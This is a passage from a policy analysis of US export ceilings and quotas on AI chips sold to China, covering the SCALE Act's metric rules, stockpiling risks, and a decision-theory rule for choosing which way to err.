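A formula based on measured performance would be safer than one based on a trend. BIS could publish the formula in advance, for example setting the ceiling at 110% of the tested speed of the best chip that meets the production requirement, and apply it whenever new test results arrived. Officials would still have to judge which chips meet the production requirement, but they could not quietly change the margin at the same time.

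The best arrangement is probably a yearly review on a fixed date, plus an increase in the ceiling during the year if a new Chinese chip clearly qualifies. The fixed date would prevent long gaps like those of the 1990s. Requiring strong evidence for an early increase would limit the damage from exaggerated Chinese announcements. BIS should also publish each calculation so that an auditor could repeat it, which GAO could not do in 2006.

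### Mistakes that outlast the revision

A yearly revision can correct the ceiling, but it cannot bring back chips already in China. IFP found that developers train leading models on each generation of chips for about four years, so the effects of a mistake probably last roughly that long. For example, AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that arrived before the US tightened its rules in 2023.

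In 2006 the Defense Department made the opposite argument about supercomputers. It told GAO that computers last three to six years on average, so many of the machines licensed since 2002 were already becoming obsolete. GAO replied that a machine no longer useful to the US government might still have military uses elsewhere. Both points apply to AI chips, and the previous section's rough figures show how both can be true.

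Suppose BIS mistakenly allows an extra 300,000 H200s when China has the equivalent of 800,000 and the US has 8 million. China's total rises by more than a third, and the extra chips equal 3.8% of the US total. If the US total triples each year, that share falls to 1.3% after one year and 0.4% after two. The chips keep working, but the mistake does most of its harm early. Chinese developers keep the models they train in that time and what they learn from their experiments.

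BIS can make up for such a mistake if it calculates each year's quota from China's total stock, because the extra 300,000 chips then automatically reduce later quotas. The January 2026 cap has no such correction. BIS can also limit the damage by issuing short-lived licences for small batches, so that it can stop the undelivered part of an order after discovering an error.

A mistaken refusal can also have lasting effects. Once a company has paid to move to Ascend, a higher ceiling the next year removes only one of its reasons to stay with Huawei. But customers sometimes return to Nvidia, as DeepSeek did for training. Several large Chinese companies also bought H200s after more than a year of interrupted access to its chips.

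Whether a refusal drives customers away depends largely on whether Huawei has chips to sell them. Return to the earlier example in which Chinese buyers want 1.5 million chips and the US considers exporting 500,000:

| Chinese output | Sales that Chinese chipmakers gain if the US refuses | Extra chips for China if the US approves |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | none | 500,000 |
| 1,400,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |

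While Chinese chip output is low, mistakenly refusing an export sends few customers to Huawei, but mistakenly approving one adds a lot of computing power in China. Once Chinese factories nearly meet demand, a mistaken refusal sends many customers to Huawei and a mistaken approval adds little computing power. In doubtful cases, the rule should therefore favor refusal at first and approval later.

### Stockpiling and stable rules

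Buyers who expect a tighter ceiling have a reason to order early, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory before the 2024 controls. A longer warning lets them buy more. If Chinese companies normally imported 50,000 chips a month and tripled their orders when the US announced a stricter limit, they would get 600,000 extra chips with six months' notice and 200,000 with two.

The notice period of the 1990s did not cause this problem because it applied to increases. Buyers who expect a higher limit have a reason to wait, which can reduce sales for a few months but does not create a stockpile. BIS could likewise give notice only before raising a ceiling. A quota with monthly or quarterly limits would also prevent a rush, however much warning buyers had.

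The SCALE Act's rule against lowering the ceiling mostly removes the fear of a tighter limit, but its production test could bring that fear back. Buyers who saw the leading Chinese chip's share of demand drop towards 25% would have good reason to stockpile before the next assessment.

Chipmakers worry more about sudden cuts, like the one that left Nvidia with unsold H20s. One of the SCALE Act's stated aims is to "provide business stability in export controls" through a systematic, repeatable process.

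The policy can be stable even if the ceiling changes. Computer manufacturers in the 1990s complained mainly that the export limit changed too slowly. Chipmakers need to know how BIS will calculate the next ceiling and how long a chip that complies today will remain legal to export. BIS could guarantee, for instance, that exporters may sell any approved chip for two years, within the quota, unless BIS finds a serious threat. That guarantee would reduce the government's freedom to correct a mistake, so it would be safest with a small quota.

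### Changing the properties that the ceiling measures

Changing the measure of performance is harder than raising or lowering the ceiling. In 1995, Goodman and colleagues warned that CTP was becoming a poor way to decide which machines to control. In 2000, government and industry experts told GAO that it was outdated and invalid. The government didn't replace it until 2006, partly because critics agreed on its faults but not on a successor. GAO described three other ways of measuring individual computers and found that none would solve the problem of clusters.

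The SCALE Act would deliberately slow such changes. The U.S. House draft gives the Commerce Secretary 180 days to establish the metrics and up to 90 more to submit the first assessment of Chinese hardware. The Secretary could not add, change or remove a metric until 24 months after that assessment. If officials used all the time allowed, the original metrics could not change until about 33 months after the bill became law. At Nvidia's long-run rate of improvement, chip speeds would nearly quadruple in that time.

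The wait would stop officials from loosening the ceiling by redefining it, as the 2006 change did for supercomputers, but it would also keep them from responding to new designs. For example, if the first set of metrics counted only DRAM bandwidth, the Secretary could not add a limit on SRAM when chips like the Groq 3 became common. The bill lets the Secretary include more than the three required metrics at the start, but to choose them well, officials would have to predict the next few years of chip design.

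After the 24 months, the Secretary would have to give Congress 90 days' notice of any change, with a detailed justification and an estimate of its effect on the ceiling. Either the House Foreign Affairs Committee or the Senate Banking Committee could then block a modification or removal, but not a new metric, by objecting in writing. A new metric generally makes the ceiling stricter because a chip has one more limit to meet, so the procedure makes tightening easier than loosening.

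This goes further than the 1997 law, under which a President could send Congress a poor justification and raise the limit anyway. But the committees' power covers only the metrics, not the yearly ceiling, which affects exports more immediately. A court may also strike down this power. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a law, and an objection from a single committee has even less authority.

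A drafting problem could let BIS base the yearly ceiling on old data. The bill requires an assessment within 90 days of "each update to the metrics", and the Secretary must use the findings to set a ceiling every year. If an update means a change of metric, no further assessment would be due for at least two years. BIS could then set the second yearly ceiling from an assessment about 15 months old, by which time a reference chip improving at Nvidia's rate would be 1.8 times as fast. The bill's statement of policy refers to annual assessments, so its drafters probably wanted new data every year. Congress could fix the problem by giving the assessments their own deadline.

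### Which way to err

AI Frontiers would have officials lean towards larger exports if they worry more about needless harm to American companies than about underestimating China. A standard result from decision theory turns that choice into a number. Suppose the harm from a wrong ceiling grows in proportion to the size of the error. If each unit by which it is too high costs a, and each unit by which it is too low costs b, officials should set the ceiling so that the chance of its being too high is:

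b / (a + b)

If they think setting the ceiling too high is three times as harmful as setting it too low, they should accept a 25% chance of setting it too high. If they think both errors are equally harmful, they should set it at the middle of their estimates.

The 910C shows how much difference this makes. Suppose officials think the right reference figure could be anywhere between its working performance of about 9,500 TPP and its rated 12,000, with every value equally likely, and then add 10%:

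| View of the two errors | Reference figure (TPP) | Ceiling (TPP) |
|---|---|---|
| Too high is three times as harmful | 10,125 | 11,100 |
| Equally harmful | 10,750 | 11,800 |
| Too low is three times as harmful | 11,375 | 12,500 |

The most and least cautious ceilings differ by only about 12%, and all three exclude the H200. The argument over which way to err is therefore less important than its prominence suggests when estimating a known chip's performance, but it matters much more when estimating production. The choice between the 910C and the 950DT as the reference chip changes the ceiling by half, and the quota can range from several hundred thousand chips to none depending on the estimate of China's total computing power.

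Licensing too few chips is also easier to correct than licensing too many. If BIS licenses 100,000 chips and later finds that 200,000 would have been acceptable, it can license the rest within months. Some buyers will have turned to Huawei by then, but few can do so while its chips are scarce. If BIS licenses 200,000 and later finds that the right number was 100,000, it has to wait for the extra chips to become outdated. Until Chinese supply comes much closer to demand, the better policy is to start with small quotas and raise them quickly when the evidence supports it.
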